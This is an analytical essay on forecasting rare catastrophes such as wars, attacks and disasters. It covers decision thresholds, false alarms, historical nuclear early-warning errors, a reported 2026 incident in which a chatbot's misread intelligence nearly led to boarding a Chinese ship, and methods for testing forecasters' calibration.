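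With a threshold of 0.1%, forecasts of 2% and 20% both justify the precaution, but confusing 0.05% with 0.5% reverses the decision. If the true risk is 0.5% and the forecast is 0.05%, the government skips the precaution and loses $5 million on average instead of spending $1 million. If the true risk is 0.05% and the forecast is 0.5%, it spends $1 million to avoid an average loss of $500,000. The low forecast wastes eight times as much money as the high one, but both errors add the same 0.00002 to the expected Brier score. The correction that improved AIA Forecaster's average score would also move a 1% forecast across this threshold, to 0.035%.

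Suppose a $1 million precaution would prevent a $1 billion loss, so it is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that thinks estimates of 0.05% and 0.5% are equally likely to be right should buy it, because their average is 0.275%. This reasoning favours cheap precautions against poorly understood catastrophes, but it wastes money if the forecasts are consistently too high. If a system puts each of a thousand different catastrophes at 0.275%, a government that buys a precaution against each spends $1 billion. If those forecasts are ten times too high, the precautions prevent an average loss of only $275 million.

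The rule also needs the loss from missing an event and the loss from intervening unnecessarily, and a forecaster usually knows neither. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes problems that test whether language models recognise that both are needed. In one, missing the event leaves the decision-maker 1,000 worse off, but an unnecessary intervention is described only as taking about 45 minutes. The correct answer is to give a probability, point out that the loss from an unnecessary intervention is missing, and make no decision.

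If people disagree about the costs, an analyst can report the threshold and leave the decision to them. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020), which applies decision theory to research on conflict, suggests reporting, for example, that a policy is worthwhile if it costs no more than about 43% of what the bad outcome would cost. For a policy that reduces the risk without eliminating it, this limit is the probability of the outcome without the policy minus the probability with it. Estimating that difference requires a causal forecast.

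### Why most alarms are false

A warning system that gives alarms instead of probabilities can miss an event or raise a false alarm. Suppose it detects 90% of events and raises a false alarm in 1% of the cases without one. If the base rate is 0.1%, a million cases include 1,000 events, and the system detects 900 of them. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, so only 8.3% of its alarms are real. The table shows how this percentage changes with the base rate.

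| Base rate | Real alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Risk after an alarm | Risk after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.102% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0.010% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% | 0.001% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.0001% |

An alarm that is false eleven times out of twelve can still be useful. With a base rate of 0.1% and the costs above, a government pays $1 million per case if it always takes the precaution and loses the same amount on average if it never does. If it acts only on alarms, it pays an average of about $11,000 per case for precautions and loses $100,000 to missed events, which is 89% less than under either of the other policies.

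At either end of the table, the same system's alarm doesn't affect what the government should do. If the base rate is 1%, the risk is slightly above the 0.1% threshold even without an alarm, so the government should always act. If the base rate is 0.001%, the risk is below the threshold even after an alarm, so the government should never act. Someone whose estimate of the base rate is wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred may therefore make the wrong decision even with a good detector.

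*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) weighs missed clinical events against preventive treatment using only the ratio of the intervention's cost to the event's cost. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if this ratio is smaller than the share of alarms that are real multiplied by the share of events that the intervention prevents. If 8.3% of alarms are real and the intervention prevents half of the events, acting is worthwhile as long as the intervention costs no more than 4.1% of what the event would cost.

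*Predicting Local Violence* (Blair, Blattman and Hartman, 2014) describes a similar trade-off in Liberia. The researchers used data from 242 communities to forecast violence in 2012 before collecting data on that year's outcomes. Their model predicted up to 88% of the violence but gave so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was only 33% to 50%. If violence occurred in fewer than half of the communities, forecasting peace everywhere would have been more accurate but useless to peacekeepers. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to a missed outbreak and a wasted patrol, though the two are rarely equally bad.

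Conflict researchers often set the threshold without comparing the harm of a missed conflict with that of a false alarm. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), for example, uses a threshold that produced about as many alarms as there had been conflicts in the last month of its training data. This is reasonable for mapping hits and misses. But if a missed conflict does a hundred times as much harm as a needless intervention, a government would want far more alarms than conflicts.

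The same paper points out that a "false" alarm may have been a sound forecast. Its model kept predicting violence in north-eastern Nigeria after the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015, and the paper argues that the long-term risk there never went away. That may well be right, but the same argument could excuse any false alarm. We can only tell whether violence follows as often as the model implies by counting outcomes over many alarms.

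### Putting a price on prevention

Mueller and the economist Christopher Rauh built a model of conflict prevention that includes the costs of both errors: failing to prevent an avoidable war and wasting money on a country that would have stayed at peace. Their forecasting system estimates each country's risk of conflict, and a decision-maker then chooses the number of interventions that minimises the total cost of conflict and intervention.

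In a model of this kind, the decision-maker can start with the country at greatest risk and work down the list. By the cost-loss rule, each intervention is worth its cost as long as the country's risk is above C/(eL). Suppose an intervention costs $1 billion and a conflict costs $100 billion. The threshold is 5% if the intervention prevents one conflict in five, and 2% if it prevents one in two. In the earlier example of a peaceful country, a strong warning sign raised the risk from 0.3% to 2.9%, which is high enough to justify the more effective intervention but not the less effective one.

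Mueller and Rauh estimate that intervening before conflicts start would save more than $1 trillion if the interventions are relatively ineffective and $13 trillion if they are effective. Both figures come from a deliberately simple model, and the wide gap between them reflects assumptions about what interventions achieve, which can't be settled by forecasting. The estimates still support the claim that prevention can save money even when many of the interventions turn out to have been unnecessary.

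*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025), a record of a European Commission workshop, reports another widely used figure from a study with the International Monetary Fund, which found that a dollar spent on prevention can save up to $103. That figure is a best case. The saving per dollar already depends on how likely conflict was where the money was spent, so turning the figure into a probability threshold of about 1% would be a mistake.

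### Trust after false alarms

These calculations assume that people respond to the twelfth alarm as they did to the first. Suppose instead that 5% of those still responding stop after each false alarm. After eleven false alarms, only 57% would respond to a real one. Each false alarm then wastes a precaution and also reduces the response to later alarms, so the threshold for issuing an alarm should be somewhat higher.

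Some of the best records come from tornado warnings in the United States. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that lost trust caused the extra deaths, but the association is large enough to take seriously.

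An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found a weaker effect. Participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. The aid's false-alarm rate varied between groups. Decisions were worse when the rate was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. Perhaps people forgive a false alarm more easily if they knew beforehand that the danger was unlikely. However, the participants saw the outcome of every decision, and people can't get that feedback for rare catastrophes.

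A single alert can also affect trust, as Israel found after May 1973 passed without a war. Some policymakers already distrust modern conflict forecasts, which have had little chance to be wrong. Schvitz and colleagues describe resistance among policymakers to decisions based on algorithms, as well as a lack of money for early action. In a survey for the workshop, most of the policymakers said they used quantitative data regularly, but few used AI tools. They mentioned poor access, lack of training and doubts about the data. Fewer false alarms would probably do little to reduce most of these obstacles.

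Organisations can partly protect a response from fading trust by agreeing on it in advance. OCHA (2022), the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, develops triggers that release money once a forecast passes a set threshold. Its pilots had covered only climate events and disease outbreaks, and it was still examining whether it could add conflict. A conflict trigger would be harder to design, because armed groups could learn the threshold and try to influence the data used in the forecast.

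### When the response is dangerous

The cost-loss rule treats the precaution as a fixed expense, but a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Suppose that launching after a real attack saves B lives and launching after a false alarm costs D lives. Launching saves lives on average only if pB is greater than (1 − p)D, or

p > D / (B + D).

If B and D are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a launch would save a tenth as many lives as a mistaken launch would take, the threshold is 91%. An 8% chance that an alarm is real is therefore far too low to justify a launch, though it is ample reason for a minor precaution.

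Very few warning systems could reach such a threshold alone. Suppose a surprise attack has a 1% chance each year, or about 1 in 36,500 each day. For an alarm to raise the probability of an attack to 50%, a system that detects 90% of attacks could give only one false alarm in about 110 years, but the American system gave two serious ones within seven months.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had got into the live computer system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip put 2s in place of 0s in the count of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers saw that the numbers at different command posts were inconsistent and that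 the sensors again showed no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five missile launches from the United States. Its satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no second sensor that could confirm or rule out an attack in time. He reported the warning as a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

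In the two American cases, independent evidence corrected the mistake. An alarm from the detector described earlier has an 8.3% probability of being real. If a second, independent detector of the same quality also gives an alarm, the probability rises to 89%. If the second detector gives no alarm, it falls to 0.9%. But if both detectors send their data through the same faulty chip, the second alarm may add no information.

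Three successful checks are weak evidence that the next one will work. If such checks failed one time in five, three in a row would still succeed 51% of the time. Safer procedures reserve the highest threshold for irreversible actions and allow checks and limited alerts at much lower probabilities. Even limited alerts carry some danger, because an opponent who sees bomber crews starting their engines may think they are preparing to attack.

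### The Chinese ship

In 2026 a language model contributed to a different kind of false alarm. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It described the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

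According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

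One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". This may overstate the danger, since the boarding never happened and might have led only to a diplomatic crisis. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

Better calibration of forecasts would not have fixed this. The question was about cargo already on the ship, not a future event, and the published accounts mention no probability. The analyst failed to check the chatbot's answer against the evidence, and the familiar format then made the answer look like an ordinary intelligence finding. Commanders who thought the conclusion was an analyst's had little reason to ask where it came from.

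Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error occurred under direct human supervision. Supervision helps little if the supervisor trusts the answer. Defense One (2026) cites a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot's default replies made users more confident but no closer to the truth. But people also caught this error by going back to the original data, much as officers had in 1979.

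The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching them. Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations by inspectors general. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), their letter also mentioned reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab in Iran. The senators relied on public reports in both cases, so their letter does not independently confirm either.

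### Numbers, rankings and words

A ranking is often enough when resources are fixed. An agency that can afford ten missions needs to know which ten countries to choose, and probabilities that are all five times too high give the same ten as calibrated ones. But every ranking has a top ten, even in a year when no country is in much danger, so an agency deciding whether to pay for five missions or fifty needs probabilities. It also needs to know where a mission would help most, which may not be where the risk is greatest.

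Plain words work better than a number when people have little time and should all do the same thing. Residents in the path of a flood need to be told to leave now and which road to take. Vague words for probabilities are much less useful, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility". A number is best when the recipients face different costs. A 0.5% risk of attack may justify testing a hospital's generator but not closing a factory for a month.

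The policymakers in the workshop survey had little time and wanted tools that were easy to use. The workshop suggested that chatbots could provide simple, actionable insights. A short summary can save time, but the report on the Chinese ship was short and easy to use and still wasn't safe to rely on. A summary would be safer if it included the probability and the evidence behind it, and clearly marked which parts a language model had written.

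For some catastrophes, we can't have much confidence in any single probability. The 81 years without a surprise nuclear attack are only weak evidence that the yearly risk is 0.03% rather than 0.3%. A government can still make many decisions without knowing which is right. Suppose a precaution is fully effective but has to be renewed every year. It is worthwhile at both levels of risk if it costs less than 0.03% of the harm an attack would cause, and not worthwhile at either if it costs more than 0.3%. The choice between the two estimates matters only when the cost is in between.

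## How calibration for rare events could be tested

When a decision depends on whether a risk is 0.03% or 0.3%, someone has to check the forecaster's calibration. The most direct way is to collect many events to which the forecaster assigned the same small probability and count how many happen.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a system gives each of 800 independent events a 1% chance. About eight should happen if the system is right, and about sixteen if the true risk is 2%. An examiner could fail the system if thirteen or more happen. A calibrated system would then fail about 6% of the time, and the doubled risk would be detected about 80% of the time. If each forecast were 0.1%, the examiner would need 8,000 forecasts to expect eight events. Detecting a tenfold error takes far fewer forecasts, because two events are then enough to fail the system.

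| Stated risk | Forecasts needed if the true risk is twice as high | Forecasts needed if it is ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 3,000 |

If none of n events happens, the examiner can still put an upper limit on the risk. If the true risk of each event is r, the chance that none happens is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A run of 3,000 forecasts without an event therefore makes a risk above 0.1% unlikely. By the same standard, the 81 years without a surprise nuclear attack make only a yearly risk above 3.7% unlikely, and that limit is twelve times the higher of the two estimates compared earlier.

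These numbers assume independent events, but one war can set off others. If questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 questions on each of 40 crises and a correlation of 0.2, the 800 questions are worth only 167.

Links between questions also reward reckless forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions asked in 2023 about American politics in 2025. A forecaster who assumed that one party would win the presidential election, and answered every question accordingly, had about an even chance of an excellent score. The chance is higher with rare catastrophes. Suppose a regional war has a 5% chance of starting during a test, and would cause a hundred of the events being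 forecast, none of which would happen otherwise. An honest forecaster gives each event 5%. One who gives each event zero will have the better Brier score 95% of the time, although its expected score is worse (0.05 against 0.0475, where lower is better). The paper recommends testing over several separate periods, but with a 5% risk per period, it could take dozens of periods to show that always answering zero is the worse strategy.

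Mistakes in recording outcomes can also make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decides how automatically generated questions turned out. If the tool wrongly marks 1% of non-events as events, then events with a true risk of 0.1% will seem to happen about 1.1% of the time, and a calibrated forecaster's probabilities will look eleven times too low. At these probabilities, people need to check every recorded event against the original sources.

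### Small errors in the scores

Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, the same as the opposite mistake. It adds much more to the expected log score:

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014.

Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% lowers a forecaster's log score, on average, by about twice as much as saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%. If one forecaster always says 1%, another always says 0.1% on the same questions, and the truth is 1%, the first needs roughly 700 questions for a 95% chance of leading on the log score and roughly 1,300 for the same chance on the Brier score.

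An average score can hide errors on rare events, as it could on ForecastBench, or great skill at forecasting them. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly, but knows only the base rate for the others, has an average Brier score of 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves its score on the common ones from 0.25 to 0.15. Its lower average, 0.099, makes it look clearly better. Anyone interested in rare events therefore has to score them separately.

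### The forecaster's dilemma

Waiting for disasters and checking who predicted them is a tempting but flawed way to test calibration for rare events. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) shows that scoring forecasts only on the catastrophes that happened rewards alarmists. Suppose war follows ten of 1,000 crises. On those ten, a calibrated forecaster who always says 1% has a Brier score of 0.98, where lower is better, and an alarmist who always says 90% has a score of 0.01. Over all 1,000 crises, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.0099 and the alarmist 0.80.

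The same thing happens with forecasts of size. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a more variable unpredictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part, and another knew only the overall distribution. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but added a large constant to every forecast. The table gives their average CRPS (lower is better).

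| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% only | All outcomes, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Knows the overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist had by far the worst score on the full record but the best on the largest outcomes. When the predictable part was large enough, the extremist lost on the largest outcomes too. Judging forecasters only by disasters is therefore most misleading for events that are hard to predict, such as the outbreak of war.

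*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that scoring forecasts only for cases in which an extreme event occurred can make examiners dismiss good forecasts and gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two recent studies that did this. Examiners can safely select cases by the forecast instead, for example by checking every case with a forecast above 5%, because the forecaster made each forecast before the outcome.

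### Weighted scores and tail calibration

The last column of the table uses a threshold-weighted CRPS. It adds up Brier scores only for thresholds above some level r, such as 10,000 deaths:

∫ᵣ^∞ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

It still includes every case, so someone who predicts 50,000 deaths in every crisis pays for each false alarm.

But weighting can't make up for a lack of extreme events. Lerch and colleagues compared scores on samples large enough to contain about five extreme outcomes. The ordinary log score was often better than the weighted scores at identifying the correct forecast, because it also used the information in the other outcomes.

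*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic limit. No proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from forecasts with the wrong tail, and the paper proves that using several rules together doesn't help. Two forecasts can agree up to an enormous death toll and differ greatly beyond it, yet have almost the same expected score, because outcomes that large are so improbable.

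They propose checking the tail directly. The examiner chooses a high threshold t and calculates an occurrence ratio:

number of outcomes above t / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t.

Suppose a system forecasts the death tolls of 200 conflicts, and its probabilities of more than 10,000 deaths add up to 8. If 16 conflicts pass that level, twice the expected number, the system has probably underestimated how often conflicts become so large. To check severity, the examiner then finds the percentile of each of the 16 actual tolls in the system's own distribution of tolls above 10,000 for that conflict. These percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. If most are above 90, the system underestimates how much worse a large conflict can get. Both checks are necessary because a system can pass one and fail the other.

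Allen and colleagues applied this to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections that assumed different shapes for the distribution of rainfall. One had a CRPS about 1% better but was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain, while the other was calibrated overall and in the tail. Anyone choosing by the CRPS would have picked the wrong one for flood warnings. However, roughly 400 cases exceeded even the highest threshold, 15 millimetres in a day, whereas only about five of the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 are in the top 5%.

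### Evidence that accumulates

An examiner can test a system without fixing the number of forecasts in advance. In one such test, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against the system by following a rival forecast. If the system gives an event probability p and the rival forecast gives it q, the gambler's money is multiplied by q/p when the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) when it doesn't. If the system's probabilities are correct, the gambler can expect no profit. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20. The examiner can therefore check the total after every outcome and fail the system as soon as the gambler has at least $20.

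Suppose the gambler starts with $1, the system always forecasts 0.1%, and the rival always forecasts 1%. Each event multiplies the gambler's money by 10, and each non-event multiplies it by 0.991. If 1% is correct, the money reaches $20 after fewer than 300 forecasts on average. If no events happen, it falls to 5 cents after 331 forecasts, which is 20-to-1 evidence for the system over the rival. The logarithm of the gambler's money is the difference between the two log scores, so the test needs no new scoring rule.

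Ville's result holds even if an opponent chooses the questions or reacts to past forecasts, as long as each bet comes before the outcome. But the gambler profits only from errors that the rival forecast exploits. A rival forecast of 1% for every event will not expose a system that is right overall but wrong about wars. The method also has to wait for outcomes. With one forecast a year, it would take about 1,100 years without the event to favour a yearly risk of 0.03% over 0.3% by 20 to 1.

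### Pooling and extrapolation

One alternative to waiting for enough catastrophes is to pool questions on different subjects. An examiner could ask an AI forecaster thousands of questions about coups, bankruptcies, storms and resignations, and check whether events it gives a 0.1% chance happen about 0.1% of the time. This can show whether its small probabilities are right on average, but it could miss a large error on one subject. If the forecaster gave a 0.1% chance to each of 100 surprise attacks that really had a 1% chance, the error would add only about one event to the expected total.

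Question pools also tend to consist of questions that are easy to write. In a ForecastBench set that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from ACLED's conflict data and followed a few templates, many about whether the number of violent events would rise. Good answers to these would not show that a system can forecast the start of a war between states.

Another substitute is to test forecasts of smaller or earlier events, such as border clashes, and extrapolate to the catastrophe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extrapolation to estimate whether a language model that behaves well in a small test will do something dangerous after many more requests. They measured each test request's probability of producing a dangerous answer, which they could do even when the probability was tiny. They then used the ten highest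 values to fit a curve relating the highest probability to the number of requests.

On this curve, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the most dangerous request in 100 has a probability of one in 100 million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of one in a million, the factor is 0.75. After two more tenfold increases, the most dangerous request in 100,000 should have a probability of about one in 2,400.

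When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is good for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error could change many decisions. The method assumes that later requests resemble the test requests and that the people making them don't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes experiments in which the extrapolated risk was too low because a rare, high-risk kind of task was usually missing from the test sample but appeared in use.

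Conflict forecasters also can't measure how close each past crisis came to war, and they can't rerun one, such as the Cuban missile crisis, to find out. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, could calculate a request's probability of a bad answer or submit the same request many times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) cites newer methods that need fewer repetitions, such as importance sampling, which draws rare outputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

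### Backtests and leaked answers

A backtest gives immediate results. For a statistical model, researchers can withhold all data from after the forecast date, as the VIEWS organisers did. This is harder with an AI forecaster, because its training data may describe the outcome or it may find the outcome in a search.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues collected web pages for 393 resolved questions, using Google's date filter to exclude anything published after each question opened (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026). For 41% of the questions, at least one page still gave away the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%. They also tested a language model on 93 questions with such leaks. Its Brier score was 0.24 when it received only pages without leaks and 0.11 when it received pages with strong hints or the answer itself. Always answering 50% would score 0.25,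 and lower scores are better.

A page can also reveal that a catastrophe did not happen. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their relations that ran to 2025 and included no war. Sometimes a question's inclusion in the test reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so if the question is used in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be "no". Similarly, a system asked in 2026 whether a nuclear war destroyed civilisation in 2025 can infer from being asked that it did not.

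Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't make it perform as if it didn't know. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions, and found a 52% gap in performance between pretended and real ignorance.

Leakage distorts results most for surprising events with heavy news coverage, which describes most disasters. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses w for how far leaked knowledge moves a forecast from its value without the leak towards the outcome, so that at w = 1 the forecast matches the outcome. The leak removes a share w(2 − w) of the Brier penalty. Suppose the forecast for an invasion would have been 5% without the leak, and the invasion happened. The penalty would be 0.90. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 52.5%, reduces the penalty by three quarters, to 0.23.

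Developers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. The check falsely suggested leakage in four of the five, because models legitimately have more information about events close to their cutoff. It is better to test for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, or to compare the model with a similar one that can't have been trained on the answers.

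Saving the evidence in advance prevents forecasters from finding the outcomes through search. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) stored about 10,000 web pages for each of 1,417 questions from October 2025 and let AI forecasters search only those pages. Their test can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, but forecasting 0.1% when the correct probability is 1% worsens the expected score by only 0.00008, which is fifty times too small to detect. The test is more useful for diagnosing why forecasts go wrong. Human experts studied the best agent's worst forecasts and found that it mainly misjudged leaders' incentives and whether they would carry out their stated plans, which someone forecasting attacks also has to judge.

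Even without leaks, a backtest can't show how an opponent would react once someone uses the forecasts, as in the example of the stadium and the market.

### Consistency checks

Some errors can be detected without knowing any outcomes, because the laws of probability connect different forecasts. For example, war by December can't be less likely than war by June of the same year. If a country with no coup so far has a 1% chance of one in each month, the chance over a year is 11.4%, so a 2% forecast for the year is inconsistent with the monthly forecasts. Conditional forecasts also have to agree with the overall forecast. If the risk of attack is 30% with mobilisation and 1% without it, and the chance of mobilisation is 50%, the overall risk must be 15.5%.

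An examiner can ask an AI forecaster thousands of such questions in an afternoon, even about events that have never happened. A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, though it doesn't show which. Consistent answers prove much less, because a system that gives every war a probability of zero never contradicts itself. Dawid's coherent forecaster would also pass every check, even if it were badly calibrated.

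### Replayed worlds

Researchers can test forecasts of rare events in simulations, which can be rerun, unlike real history. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) saved simulated cities, strategy games and epidemics partway through, then played each one forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens is an estimate of its true probability, so researchers can compare a forecast with that share instead of with a single outcome. One question replayed this way is enough to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from 1%, which would take hundreds of real questions.

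In the city simulator, all 24 language models overestimated events with a true probability of 5% or less. Their average forecasts for these events ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. But some of this gap comes from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. The models saw only a written report on each city. If a report is compatible with any risk from 0 to 10%, then 5% is a sensible forecast, but it will look too high if the researchers keep only the questions where the true risk was below 5%.

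The researchers left out events that never happened in 1,000 replays, so their test can't cover probabilities much below one in 1,000. More replays could extend it. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million replays. Each replay simulates ten years of a city in 110 milliseconds, so a million would take about 30 hours on one processor core.

Replays can also measure the effect of a response. In the epidemic simulator, Lee and colleagues ran the same outbreak with and without vaccination, a comparison that no government can make in a real crisis. But models that forecast well in a simulation may not do so in the real world. The models' ranking in simulation correlated strongly with two leaderboards based on real questions (0.90 and 0.86) but only weakly with ForecastBench (0.37). The computer-controlled players also don't read the forecasts, so these simulations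 can't show how an opponent would exploit those forecasts.

### Exercises with human opponents

People can play the opponent instead. The organisers could turn the example of the stadium and the market into a game with more targets, pay players for successful attacks, and randomly choose in each round whether to show players the system's forecasts. Suppose the system gives a target a 5% chance of being attacked, and players attack it in 5% of rounds when the forecast is hidden and 10% when they can see it. With about 350 rounds under each condition, the organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Players could also plant false reports among the articles the system searches.

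If the players find a way to exploit the forecasts, they have found a real weakness that the developers can try to fix. If the players find none, a government with more time, money and secret information still might. The exercise also can't give a base rate for attacks, because the organisers recruited the players to attack. The main uncertainty about a real opponent may be whether it wants to attack at all.

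### Sealed forecasts and randomised responses

Developers can prevent reactions to a forecast by sealing it. They deposit an encrypted copy with an independent body before the forecast period and open it afterwards. This shows that nobody changed the forecast or acted on it. In the tests of poaching forecasts in Uganda and Cambodia, the rangers similarly did not know which areas the model had rated as risky. A sealed forecast can't warn anyone, so sealing best suits a trial period or a new system running alongside the one in use.

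It also can't reveal what would have happened without precautions that the government took for other reasons. For that, someone has to leave the response partly to chance. In the earlier example, two governments each mobilised in 100 crises and suffered about one attack, although the risk without mobilisation was 30% for one and 1% for the other. Suppose each had instead drawn lots and kept its army in barracks in ten of the crises. The first government would have had a 97% chance of at least one attack in those ten, and the second only a 10% chance. If lots withhold the response in a share h of cases, the risk without it is approximately

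attacks in cases without a response / (h × number of cases).

Three attacks in the first government's ten cases would give 3 / (0.1 × 100), or 30%.

Running the experiment would have meant about three extra attacks for the first government, which no government could justify. A lottery is acceptable when there are too few resources to help everyone anyway. If an agency can afford ten mediation missions and twenty countries are at about the same risk, it has to leave ten out, and choosing them at random does little harm.

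Lotteries also make it harder for forecasters to hide false forecasts. The dishonest forecaster described earlier announced a 12% risk without mobilisation so that the army would mobilise and nobody could test the figure. If a lottery sometimes prevents the response, such forecasts can be compared with what happens without it.

### A protocol for one warning system

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to test a system that forecasts new conflicts. Every three months, the system looks at 150 countries that have been at peace for two years and estimates, for each one, the chance that fighting will kill at least 25 people. This gives 3,000 forecasts in five years. If they average 0.5%, the ministry should expect 15 new conflicts. Links between conflicts might halve the information in this record, to the equivalent of about eight independent events, which is enough to detect a true risk twice the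 forecast. Wars between great powers are too rare for this test, so the ministry can examine forecasts of them only with consistency checks, simulations and exercises.

For each country, the system gives the probability that a conflict will begin with a mediation mission and without one. An independent body keeps a sealed copy of the forecasts. Only the officials who assign missions see them before the ministry publishes them a year later. Each quarter, the five countries at highest risk receive missions, and the officials draw lots to choose five of the next ten to receive them too. Over five years, the draws leave 100 cases without a mission. If the system gives these cases an average risk of 2% and is well calibrated, about two conflicts should begin among them.

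The main score is the log score of the forecast whose condition came true. For death tolls, the examiner also uses the threshold-weighted CRPS and the occurrence ratio above 1,000 deaths. The baselines are a constant forecast of 0.5%, a simple regression on each country's history and income, and a small panel of human forecasters. The constant forecast matters most because it could pass a calibration test without using any information about individual countries.

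A useful system should beat the constant forecast fairly soon. Suppose the system correctly assigns a probability of 3.2% to a tenth of the cases and 0.2% to the rest. If events are independent, about 700 forecasts would give 20-to-1 evidence against the constant forecast. Because conflicts can be linked, the ministry could require 400-to-1 evidence instead, which would take about 1,400 forecasts, or a little over two years.

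The ministry writes down the following limits before the first forecast.

| Check | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| All new conflicts (15 expected) | 25 or more, or 5 or fewer |
| Cases left without a mission by lot (2 expected) | 6 or more new conflicts |
| Log score against a constant 0.5% | No 400-to-1 lead after five years |
| Forecasts below 1 in 100,000 | Any new conflict |
| Exercise with human opponents | Significantly more attacks on low-rated targets when players see the forecasts |

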